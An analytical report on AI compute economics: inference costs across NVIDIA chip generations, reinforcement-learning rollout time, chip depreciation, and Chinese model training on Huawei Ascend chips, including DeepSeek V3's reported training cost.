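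Decentralised training runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculated that decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but it doubts that this will happen. It considers training over the internet at frontier scale technically feasible, but expects a shortage of chips. The largest active network it found had about a 300th of the computing speed of a leading data centre.

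## Chips for running models and for reinforcement learning

Pretraining keeps a chip's arithmetic circuits fairly busy, but generating text leaves them idle most of the time while the chip waits for data from memory. A chip that is poor value for pretraining can therefore be quite good at running models, though Khan and Mann applied the same argument to both uses.

### One token at a time

Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the user's prompt. All of its tokens are available from the start, so the chips can work on them in parallel, as in training, and arithmetic speed matters most.

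In the second phase, decode, the model generates its answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chips have to finish one before they can start the next. A processor's internal memory is far too small to hold a large model, so for every new token the chips read all the active parameters from their main memory again, do about two operations with each, and start over. They also have to read the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all the text so far. This puts a ceiling on speed:

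Maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives figures for GLM-5, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters. When the parameters are stored as 8-bit numbers, generating each token requires reading about 42 gigabytes of them from memory. A server with eight B200s has a total memory bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second, so it can generate at most 64,000 / 42, or about 1,500, tokens per second for a single user. Using 4-bit numbers doubles this limit.

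Reading 42 gigabytes takes the server about 0.66 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 2 microseconds at the B200's 8-bit peak, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would make almost no difference.

Real systems are much slower than the ceiling. SemiAnalysis reports a best result of 340 tokens per second for this server with long prompts, using software written to serve one user at a time. Ordinary software reached at most 114 tokens per second in 8-bit arithmetic, even on a newer chip. Much of the gap comes from small fixed delays, such as the time taken to start and synchronise thousands of separate programs on the chip.

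### Serving many users at once

If 100 users are waiting for their next token, the chips can read each parameter once and use it 100 times. In a model that uses all its parameters for every token, this raises total output almost 100-fold and barely slows anyone down. A B200 can do about 560 operations at 8 bits in the time it takes to load one byte. Each token needs two operations per parameter, so arithmetic becomes the limit only at around 280 users.

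A mixture-of-experts model gains less from serving many users at once, because different users' tokens go through different parts of the network. With enough users, the server has to read all 744 gigabytes of GLM-5 at every step, which takes 11.6 milliseconds and limits each user to about 86 tokens per second. Together, 280 users would get about 24,000 tokens per second, 16 times the maximum for a single user. Each user also needs memory for a key-value cache, so memory capacity limits how many users can share the chips.

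Companies can therefore choose between fast answers and cheap ones. In one of SemiAnalysis' tests, raising each user's speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from 5,900 to 200. Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was about 2.5 times as fast as the normal service and cost 6 to 12 times as much (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026, *InferenceX v2*).

Developers can use some of the idle arithmetic capacity through speculative decoding. A predictor that needs little compute guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. In one test by Patel and colleagues, a version of this cut the cost of running the model DeepSeek R1 from 25 cents to 6 cents per million tokens. It helps less when many users share the chips, because less capacity is idle.

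### What a token costs on each generation of chip

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open benchmark that measures this trade-off on real hardware. The results below are for prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, and the costs cover both. They are based on the hourly cost to a large company that owns its chips, which SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts at $1.17 for an H100, $1.73 for a B200 and $2.31 for a GB300. The B300 is nearly the same processor as the GB300, but it comes in a server of eight instead of a rack of 72.

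| Model and number format | Older and newer chip | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens, older chip | Cost per million tokens, newer chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B, 4-bit | H100, B200 | 90 | $0.051 | $0.013 | 3.8 |
| gpt-oss 120B, 4-bit | H100, B200 | 197 | $0.123 | $0.028 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek R1, 8-bit | H200, B300 | 50 | $0.21 | $0.11 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek R1, 8-bit | H200, GB300 | 57 | $0.260 | $0.075 | 3.5 |
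| DeepSeek R1, 8-bit | H100, GB300 | 45 | $0.439 | $0.074 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek R1, 8-bit | H100, GB300 | 97 | $2.106 | $0.116 | 18 |

For training, the H100 costs 12% to 74% more per operation than the B200. For running OpenAI's gpt-oss, it costs about four times as much per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B — B200 vs H100*. Part of the difference arises because the SemiAnalysis figure is based on ownership costs instead of rents. At Sarı's posted rental prices, the H100 costs 2.8 times as much per token at 90 tokens per second, which is still a much larger gap than for training.

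The B200 has only 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth, yet it produces 5.7 times as many tokens in this test. The rest of the speedup probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 can't do, and from extra room in memory for users' caches.

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, so comparing the two shows how much memory matters. On gpt-oss, SemiAnalysis finds the H200 only 2% to 7% cheaper per token at moderate speeds. On DeepSeek R1, at about 95 tokens per second, the H200 costs 44 cents per million tokens and the H100 costs $2.11. R1's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes in 8-bit numbers, and eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes of memory. CoreWeave used four GB300s to run the model but had to spread it over 16 H100s, and chips in different servers communicate over much slower links than chips in the same server.

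The H100 figures for R1 are rough. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives $4.38 per million tokens at 50 tokens per second, about ten times the figure in the comparison with the GB300. SemiAnalysis also warns that systems with separate chips for prefill and decode are not strictly comparable with others.

Links between chips explain much of the GB300's advantage over the B300. Patel and colleagues describe 32 linked chips that share one copy of R1, so each chip reads only its own 21 gigabytes. When chips are split into separate eight-chip servers, each server has to read a full copy.

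The gap widens further when the newer chip uses 4-bit numbers and the older one uses 8-bit. Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell chips produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper chips at 40 tokens per second, and 65 times as many at 116 tokens per second. On long programming tasks, SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* reports a 12-fold advantage for the B300 over the H100.

So the tenfold gap that Khan and Mann predicted exists in inference, and it can appear within a single generation of chips. But it comes mainly from memory, links and number formats, whereas their cost model emphasised the electricity used by older transistors. It also depends on running a large model at a speed for which the older chip is badly suited. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) found in *AgentX* that the H200 was competitive with the B200 per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro when few users shared it,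 but fell behind under heavy load because it ran out of memory.

Early results for Rubin vary even more. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report that engineering samples of Rubin delivered five times the GB200's performance per dollar on R1. NVIDIA's results on MLPerf's inference tests imply that each Rubin chip generates R1's tokens about 1.75 times as fast as a GB300 chip. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims a cost per token up to 35 times lower than the GB300's on DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is a best case that SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed.

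### Reinforcement learning

RL training includes inference because the model has to generate new attempts at its tasks after every update. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, notes that pretraining needs no equivalent computation because its data is fixed.

*RollPacker* (2025) found that, in a task where another model scores the attempts, generating them took 71% of the time, scoring them 7% and updating the model 22%. Generation's share depends heavily on how long the attempts are. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 84% of the time for a programming model and 91% for a mathematics model when attempts could be up to 16,000 tokens long. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%. At the low end, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that generation took at least 50% of the time for a small model with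 1.5 billion parameters.

These are shares of time, and the shares of arithmetic are very different. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so if the developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations. In *RollPacker*'s example, generation takes more than three times as long as the update, so the chips do arithmetic about a tenth as fast during generation as during the update.

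Faster inference therefore shortens RL a great deal. In *RollPacker*'s example, a chip that generated four times as fast but was otherwise no better would cut the time by more than half, while doubling only the speed of the update would save 11%.

Adding more chips is also a weaker substitute for using better chips in RL than in pretraining. In the simplest RL systems, the update can't begin until the longest attempt is finished. An attempt of 32,000 tokens takes about 11 minutes at 50 tokens per second and less than 3 minutes at 200. Extra chips can produce more attempts at once, but beyond a certain point they can't speed up a single attempt. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one round of generation for a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

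*ReFlow* (2026) describes how newer systems avoid some of the waiting: one group of chips generates attempts while another updates the model, using attempts from a slightly older version of it. The two groups can use different kinds of chips, so a developer with a few excellent chips could keep them for the updates and generate attempts on older ones with decent memory bandwidth.

### How long a chip stays useful

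Customers still rent old chips, as the rental prices of A100s and V100s show. For small models, an older chip can be cheaper. Spheron (2026), a company that rents out GPUs, calculated in April that running Meta's Llama 4 Scout cost $0.16 per million tokens on an A100 and $0.19 on an H100.

Investors disagree about how long this can last. Michael Burry, who bet against the American housing market before 2008, argued in November 2025 that technology companies were inflating their profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years. The companies also disagree with each other. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its to five and a half.

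Better software supports the longer estimates. NVIDIA (2026) reports that the GB300's output on one R1 test rose by up to 2.7 times in six months on the same hardware. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, measured a 1.7-fold gain on the B200 in six weeks. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* concludes that hardware loses value more slowly than the pace of new releases suggests.

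But those gains are on recent chips, and they make older chips less competitive. Patel and colleagues found that the H200's performance on one R1 setup hadn't changed in four months, because the software was already close to the chip's limit. Quilici and colleagues add that engineers have not focused on tuning Hopper chips for Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 is too large even for a server of eight B200s.

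The benchmark costs can be used to estimate what an old chip would earn if new ones were plentiful. If competition pushed the price of gpt-oss tokens down to what they cost to produce on a B200, an H100 would earn about 30 cents an hour at 90 tokens per second per user, which still covers its 16 cents of electricity. If the price of R1 tokens fell to their cost on a GB300 at 97 tokens per second, an H100 would earn 6 cents an hour. That is less than its electricity costs, so its owner would do better to switch it off.

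H100s rented for more than $2 an hour in 2026 because customers couldn't get enough newer chips. Burry could still prove right if that shortage ends, even though the old chips are fully used today.

### DeepSeek on Huawei's Ascend 950

In December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that the model was already serving large numbers of users on these chips. udn's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*, a Taiwanese news report, gives DeepSeek's figures for the live service. With prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 0.28 seconds, and answers arrived at 138 tokens per second.

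The Ascend 950DT has about a fifth of the GB200's peak 8-bit speed but half its memory bandwidth. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that the chip reaches about 30% of the GB200's decode output at the same response speed. Better software and spreading the model over 64 chips instead of 32 had raised its output 2.75-fold, to about 6,800 tokens per second. In prefill, a Blackwell chip is three times as fast as the 950DT.

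DeepSeek says each Ascend brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. That is about 37% of the revenue from a Blackwell chip, by TecnoAndroid's figures, but more than twice the posted rent of a B200. The Ascend figure is revenue before costs and depends on keeping the chips busy, but it suggests that the chip is usable.

DeepSeek also reduced the memory needed to serve the model. NDTV Profit's *IPO-Bound DeepSeek Launches V4.1-Flash As Smallest Model In New AI Architecture* reports that V4.1 Flash needs 890 bytes of memory per token of text, down from 3,514 in the previous Flash version. A 98,000-token prompt therefore takes 87 megabytes instead of 344, which lets each chip serve many more users at once.

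The Ascend 950's success shows that a company can run a large model competitively without NVIDIA's chips or TSMC's best manufacturing, if it can get enough weaker chips. It doesn't show that old chips are good enough, because the Ascend 950 is new.

When DeepSeek released the larger V4-Pro in April 2026, it said that supply would stay limited until Huawei produced more Ascend 950 systems, and that the model's price could then fall considerably, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026). The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that by September, Huawei had raised the 950DT's price by 60% because components were scarce. DeepSeek was planning a data centre with at least 160,000 of the chips. If each produced 30% of a GB200's output, they would generate about as much text as 48,000 GB200s.

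## Training without the best chips: evidence from China

American export controls on China cover both advanced AI chips and the equipment Chinese factories would need to make their own. Chinese developers have therefore had to use weaker chips while their American competitors bought the best ones. This provides a rough natural experiment on how much leading-edge chips matter.

The evidence from China is rough partly because export controls have not fully cut Chinese companies off from advanced foreign-made chips. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*, a New York Times article from May 2026, notes that Chinese companies can still rent NVIDIA chips in data centres abroad. The Straits Times reports that smugglers also bring modest quantities of NVIDIA's best chips into China. TSMC made many of Huawei's chips before Washington tightened the rules.

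A Chinese company may train on Huawei's chips because it can't get better ones, or because officials want it to. President Trump allowed NVIDIA to sell the H200 to China in late 2025, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate committee the following April that none had arrived. Meanwhile, the Chinese government was directing companies to buy domestic chips.

### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei's researchers have published the most detail, though the company has an interest in showing that its Ascend chips can train large models. Their paper *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes training a 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips. By the usual rule, that took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth of the example run.

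The team reports utilisation of over 52%, compared with the 38–43% that Meta got from its H100s, but the Ascend has a lower peak speed than the H100. If the team used the 910B, which has one die rather than the 910C's two, the peak was about 376 trillion operations per second. In that case, each chip sustained about 196 trillion, just under half of what Meta got from an H100, and the run took about 77 days.

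Much of the work went into reducing the time chips sat idle. The team split the model's layers across eight groups of chips, so later groups had to wait for earlier ones, and at first they spent 30% of the time waiting. Giving each group several small sets of layers instead of one large set cut this to 7% and raised utilisation to 43%. Further software changes, such as sending data while the matrix multiplications were still running, accounted for the rest of the gain.

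According to the team, Pangu Ultra beats Llama 3.1 405B on most of the harder tests with 29% as much training compute. Some of the scores are hard to believe, though. The pretrained model scored 97% on RACE-High, a reading comprehension test, while the three models it was compared with scored 50% to 57%. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the team may have scored the test differently. I would put more weight on the utilisation than on the scores.

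Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently because each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that the same team trained a model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, on about 6,000 Ascends. Utilisation rose from 18.9% on a cluster of 4,000 chips to 30%.

The team designed the model to suit the Ascend 910B. It considered about 10,000 designs using a simulator of the chip, and chose one with unusually wide layers because the chip's arithmetic is fast relative to its memory and network bandwidth. The chip's matrix circuits work on blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, so the team also made the model's matrix dimensions multiples of 256, which divide evenly into such blocks.

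The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At six operations per active parameter per token, each chip performed about 57 trillion operations per second, or 15% of the 910B's peak. This is half the published utilisation, probably because the published figure also includes the computation that relates tokens to one another, which this estimate leaves out. At this speed, training on as many tokens as Pangu Ultra would take about 105 days.

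On the team's own tests, the finished model did better than DeepSeek-R1 on seven of twelve, worse on three and equally well on two. R1 was released four months earlier.

Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) reports that Huawei later released a 505-billion-parameter model, in August, and said it had done all the pretraining on the same chip, the 910B. By then, the 910B was two generations behind Huawei's newest chip.

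### Ant Group's price comparison

Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, is a more neutral source because it doesn't sell chips. Its paper *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes training Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with 28.8 billion active parameters, on 9 trillion tokens. Training took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half as much as DeepSeek-V3. Ant used five kinds of chip because it couldn't get enough of the best ones, and it claims only that the model matches others of similar size.

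"Every FLOP Counts" puts the cost of training on a trillion tokens at 6.35 million yuan (about $880,000) with the premium chip and 5.08 million yuan ($700,000) with cheaper hardware, a saving of 20%. The paper doesn't name the chips but gives their speeds and hourly prices. The last two columns in the table here are inferred from those figures.

| Device | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion per second) | Yuan per hour | Yuan per hour for each 100 trillion | Probable chip |
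|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 7 | 1.9 | Ascend 910B |
| B | 120 | 4.5 | 3.8 | – |
| C | 312 | 10 | 3.2 | A100 |
| D | 989 | 27.5 | 2.8 | H100 or H800 |
| E | 147 | 5.64 | 3.8 | H20 |

The H800 and H20 are versions of NVIDIA's Hopper chips that the company weakened to comply with the export rules.

Only device A is cheaper than the premium chip for the same peak speed. The A100-like device C costs 15% more, and the other two cost over a third more. Ant's saving therefore almost certainly comes from device A. It is evidence that cheap Chinese chips, rather than old or weakened American ones, can lower training costs.

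The same figures can be used to estimate each chip's sustained speed. If the cheaper hardware was device A, 5.08 million yuan bought about 726,000 chip-hours, so each chip sustained 66 trillion operations per second, or 18% of its peak. Device D sustained 208 trillion, or 21% of its peak, by the same calculation. Device A would therefore have done about a third as much work per hour as device D, at about a quarter of the hourly price.

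But the saving depends on prices in China, where device D cost about $3.80 an hour. At $2 an hour, the price in the example run, device D would have been about a third cheaper to use than device A. Ant's comparison shows only that cheaper chips can be the better buy where the best ones are scarce.

Using several kinds of chip also took a lot of engineering. Ant's researchers found that tiny numerical differences between chips built up over a long run and could change the outcome. To keep fast chips from sitting idle while slow ones finished, they let each group of chips train on its own for a set time before combining results, much as in DiLoCo.

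### A large model trained on Chinese chips

By the middle of 2026, Chinese companies commonly used domestic chips for inference, but *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported that no top Chinese model was known to have been pretrained on them. There had been smaller successes. In January, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to *엔비디아 없어도 된다"…中 지푸AI, 화웨이 칩만으로 '두뇌' 만들었다* (ZDNet Korea, 2026).

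The food delivery company Meituan then released LongCat-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports the company's claim that it trained and ran the model entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made processors. On the model's page, *LongCat-2.0*, Meituan lists about 48 billion active parameters and more than 35 trillion training tokens, which implies about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Meituan also says there that training never had to return to an earlier saved version, which would be impressive for a cluster that size, but it doesn't name the chip's maker.

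If Meituan's chips ran at the speed Ant achieved with device A, 50,000 of them would finish the run in about five weeks. About 16,000 of Ant's premium chips would take the same time. Meituan seems to have made up for weaker chips by using more of them, which is possible under the duration formula.

Meituan rates LongCat-2.0 as comparable to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*. The benchmark scores in The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* partly support this. On two tests of fixing real software, LongCat-2.0 scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but lower than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

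Here are the main runs with published figures, along with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose training hardware is in dispute:

| Model | Chips | Active parameters | Tokens | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Plus (March 2025) | Five kinds | 28.8 billion | 9 trillion | 18–21% (inferred) | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Pangu Ultra (April 2025) | 8,192 Ascend | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 52% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
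| Pangu Ultra MoE (May 2025) | About 6,000 Ascend | 39 billion | – | 30% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | Disputed | 49 billion | 32 trillion | – | 9.4 × 10²⁴ |
| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | 50,000 Chinese | 48 billion | 35 trillion | – | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

None of these runs is large by American standards. LongCat-2.0 used about a fiftieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and half of what it estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The runs show that Chinese chips can train a good model at about 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody has published a run on Chinese chips at ten times that size.

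### DeepSeek's attempts to move to Huawei

DeepSeek, one of China's strongest AI developers, has used both NVIDIA's and Huawei's chips. It trained V3 and R1 on NVIDIA's H800s. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek then tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, but never completed a successful run. According to the report, DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA's chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. This account comes from unnamed people, not from DeepSeek or Huawei.

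Accounts conflict over which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, which it released in April 2026. Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model* (2026) reports that Huawei said its processors had played a part in the training, but nobody has disclosed how large a part. The Business Times reports that two unnamed people in the chip industry told The New York Times that DeepSeek still relied on NVIDIA chips for training. DeepSeek said that V4 could use Huawei's chips for inference, and it did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

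Both accounts could be true. DeepSeek might have pretrained V4 on NVIDIA chips and used Ascends for a later stage or for smaller experiments. V4 is therefore poor evidence on whether a developer can train a model like it without NVIDIA chips. If Meituan's account is accurate, LongCat-2.0, which is nearly the same size as V4 and took about the same training compute, is better evidence.

#### Post-training V4-Pro on Ascends

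In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a team including Huawei had completed the post-training of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training is any training after pretraining, such as training on worked examples. The other participants were two Shenzhen research institutes and the local campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). DeepSeek is not listed, so this was further training of a model DeepSeek had already released.

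*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical account of such work from one of the institutes, reports that utilisation was only 11.67% with the publicly available software, and that communication took up more than half of the chips' working time. One routine for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, took up 17% of the remaining time. The routine spent most of its time moving data, so the chips' arithmetic circuits were busy for less than a tenth of the time it ran.

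The engineers divided the model differently among the chips, overlapped communication with calculation, and merged many small operations into larger ones. They also built an AI agent that rewrote the slowest routines and tested each version on the hardware. Utilisation of the same chips rose to 34.22%, almost three times the starting figure.

Fine-tuning raised the model's average score on four tests of operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes, from 70% to 77%, a useful but narrow gain. The team prepared about 10,000 worked examples for it, a tiny amount of data compared with V4's 32 trillion pretraining tokens. The project shows that Ascends can train a model of this size efficiently, but not that they can do so for months without interruption.

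#### The plan for V5

DeepSeek may soon try again to train a model on Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) repeats a November report by the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, which cited several unnamed industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the Ascend 950 would be the main training chip.

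The number of chips need not be an obstacle. DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, with a combined 8-bit peak of 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At 30% utilisation, they could do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 73 days, roughly 30 times as much as training V4-Pro needed. But DeepSeek intends to use that data centre to run its models, so a training run would leave fewer chips for serving customers.

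### The gap in computing capacity

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. A training run that took a month on all of Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger, well over the longest worthwhile run under Sevilla and colleagues' formula.

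This comparison covers two sites rather than two countries. Anthropic's 2026 models also suggest that a developer can train a competitive model without a site like Colossus 2. The shortage probably harms research more than final training runs. Most R&D compute goes to work other than final runs, so a developer with little compute has to give up many experiments that would have improved its next model.

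Chinese developers do complain of limited computing power. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, blamed it for the 50 points out of 100 he gave the company's new M4 model in December, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

### How far behind Chinese models are

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Meituan's comparison of LongCat-2.0 with Gemini 3.1 Pro implies a lag of at least four months, though developers who choose their own tests tend to make the gap look small. In April, Quartz described the gap as effectively closed, with the leading models only a few percentage points apart on major benchmarks. But a few points can represent months of work on a test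 where every leading model already scores highly.

A seven-month lag is surprisingly short for such a large difference in hardware. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and two developers know the same methods, the one with a fourteenth of the compute should reach a given level of capability about 18 months later. This calculation is crude because Horinger's 7% does not measure how much compute any particular developer has. Still, it suggests that Chinese developers either have more compute than the comparison implies or are making up for the shortage in other ways.

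Rented and smuggled NVIDIA chips could explain part of the difference. In September 2026, The Straits Times reported that leading Chinese laboratories still largely trained on NVIDIA chips, and outsiders don't know how many they used or where. Chinese developers can also train on the outputs of American models, which would shorten the lag whatever chips they use.

It is also hard to tell how much of the remaining lag comes from poor chips and how much from having too few. Both problems arise because SMIC, the Chinese company that makes some of Huawei's chips, lacks the best equipment. Its chips therefore use more power, and more of them are defective. Ant's figures suggest that three cheap chips can replace one premium chip in training, which would make the shortage the more serious problem. Dan Kim, a former US Commerce Department official quoted by The Business Times, says the controls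 have limited how many advanced chips China can make.

Software complicates the comparison further. The Shenzhen engineers got nearly as large a speedup from better software as a developer would get by replacing A100s with H100s. A laboratory that struggles on Ascend chips may therefore have a software problem that will disappear in a year, and DeepSeek's failure in 2025 may have been caused by such a problem.

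The published runs are also a biased sample. Huawei, its customers and Chinese officials all have reasons to publicise successful training on domestic chips and to keep quiet about failures. DeepSeek's failed attempt became public only through unnamed sources, so other failures may well have gone unreported.

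## Training techniques that need less compute

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, yet V3 did better on most of the tests in DeepSeek's technical report. DeepSeek's chips were no faster than Meta's, but reducing the number of operations makes a training run shorter and cheaper on any chip.

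### Using only part of the network

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token passes through all 405 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token. Meta and DeepSeek trained on similar amounts of text (15.6 and 14.8 trillion tokens). By the usual rule that training compute is proportional to active parameters times tokens, nearly all of V3's saving in compute comes from its smaller number of active parameters.

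In most of V3's layers, DeepSeek replaced one large block of parameters with 257 small networks called experts. One expert processes every token. A component called the router scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, and only the eight with the highest scores process it. The layer then adds up the experts' outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

The technique's saving should be measured against a dense model of equal ability. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would probably be better than V3, so the 18-fold figure overstates the saving. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), by Ant Group researchers, compared two small models of equal ability trained on the same trillion tokens. A mixture of experts with 0.85 billion active parameters, out of about 17 billion, matched a dense model with 6.1 billion while needing about a seventh of the operations.

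Some of the saving disappears in practice because the chips have to hold all of the experts in memory, including those that a given token doesn't use, and send each token to the chips that hold its experts. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Huawei's team reached 52% utilisation with its dense Pangu model but only 30% with its mixture of experts. At those rates, a design that cuts operations sevenfold still cuts chip-hours fourfold.

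### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H800. It estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining accounted for 2.664 million of the chip-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the remaining training took 5,000.

The pretraining figure is easy to check against the size of the model and its training data:

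6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The reported 2.664 million chip-hours equal 9.6 × 10⁹ seconds, so each chip must have sustained about 343 trillion operations per second. That is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak, a little below what Meta got from its H100s. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which make each operation faster but don't reduce the number of operations, and 343 trillion is only 17% of the 8-bit peak. The reported hours are therefore quite believable. Anyone can count the parameters, because DeepSeek published the model, but outsiders have to trust the company's figure for the number of tokens.

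V3's training run was cheap because it used relatively few operations. At $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek paid about $17 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with Epoch AI's estimates of $13 million for Llama 3.1 405B and $10 million for Grok 4. The comparison is loose because Epoch's estimates are in 2023 dollars and rely partly on ownership costs, but it gives no sign that DeepSeek had found a cheaper source of computation.

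DeepSeek stated in the same report that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the cluster. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips. If H800s cost as much as H100s did in 2023, a cluster of that size would have cost roughly $125 million, including servers and network. If the final run made up 10% to 23% of R&D compute, as it did at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, the compute behind V3 would have cost about $25–60 million. Many press reports mistakenly compared the $5.6 million with American companies' total spending on AI.

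V3 is also poor evidence that a developer can do without leading-edge chips, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s. These belong to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, the newest one widely available during the training. To comply with the export rules of the time, NVIDIA had cut the bandwidth of the H800's NVLink connections from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, but it left the chip's 16-bit and 8-bit computing speeds unchanged. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slower links by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers and reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication.

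The same number of A100s, at the same utilisation, would have needed about 172 days for pretraining instead of 54.

### Better data

A model learns very little from much of the text on the web, so a developer who filters that text out can train on fewer tokens. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared many filters while keeping the model and training method fixed. The most successful was a simple classifier trained to recognise text resembling either worked answers to instructions or popular explanations from a Reddit forum. The researchers used it to score their web pages and kept the top tenth.

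They used the result to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It averaged about the same as Meta's Llama 3 8B across 53 language tests. Meta used 15 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule the better data cut training compute by a factor of 6.6. The new model did slightly worse than Meta's on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Question-and-answer text also looks much like the tests, so some of the gain may not carry over to other uses.

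### Better optimisers

The optimiser is the algorithm that turns the calculated errors into changes to the parameters. For years, nearly all developers of language models used AdamW, which keeps a running record for each parameter and uses it to adjust the size of that parameter's changes. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. It evens out the changes across the matrix so that a few dominant patterns don't account for most of them.

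The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) that the optimizer Muon needed only about half as many operations as AdamW. Stanford researchers found a smaller advantage in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), where they tuned AdamW as carefully as its rivals. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Much of the advantage in earlier comparisons had come from tuning AdamW badly.

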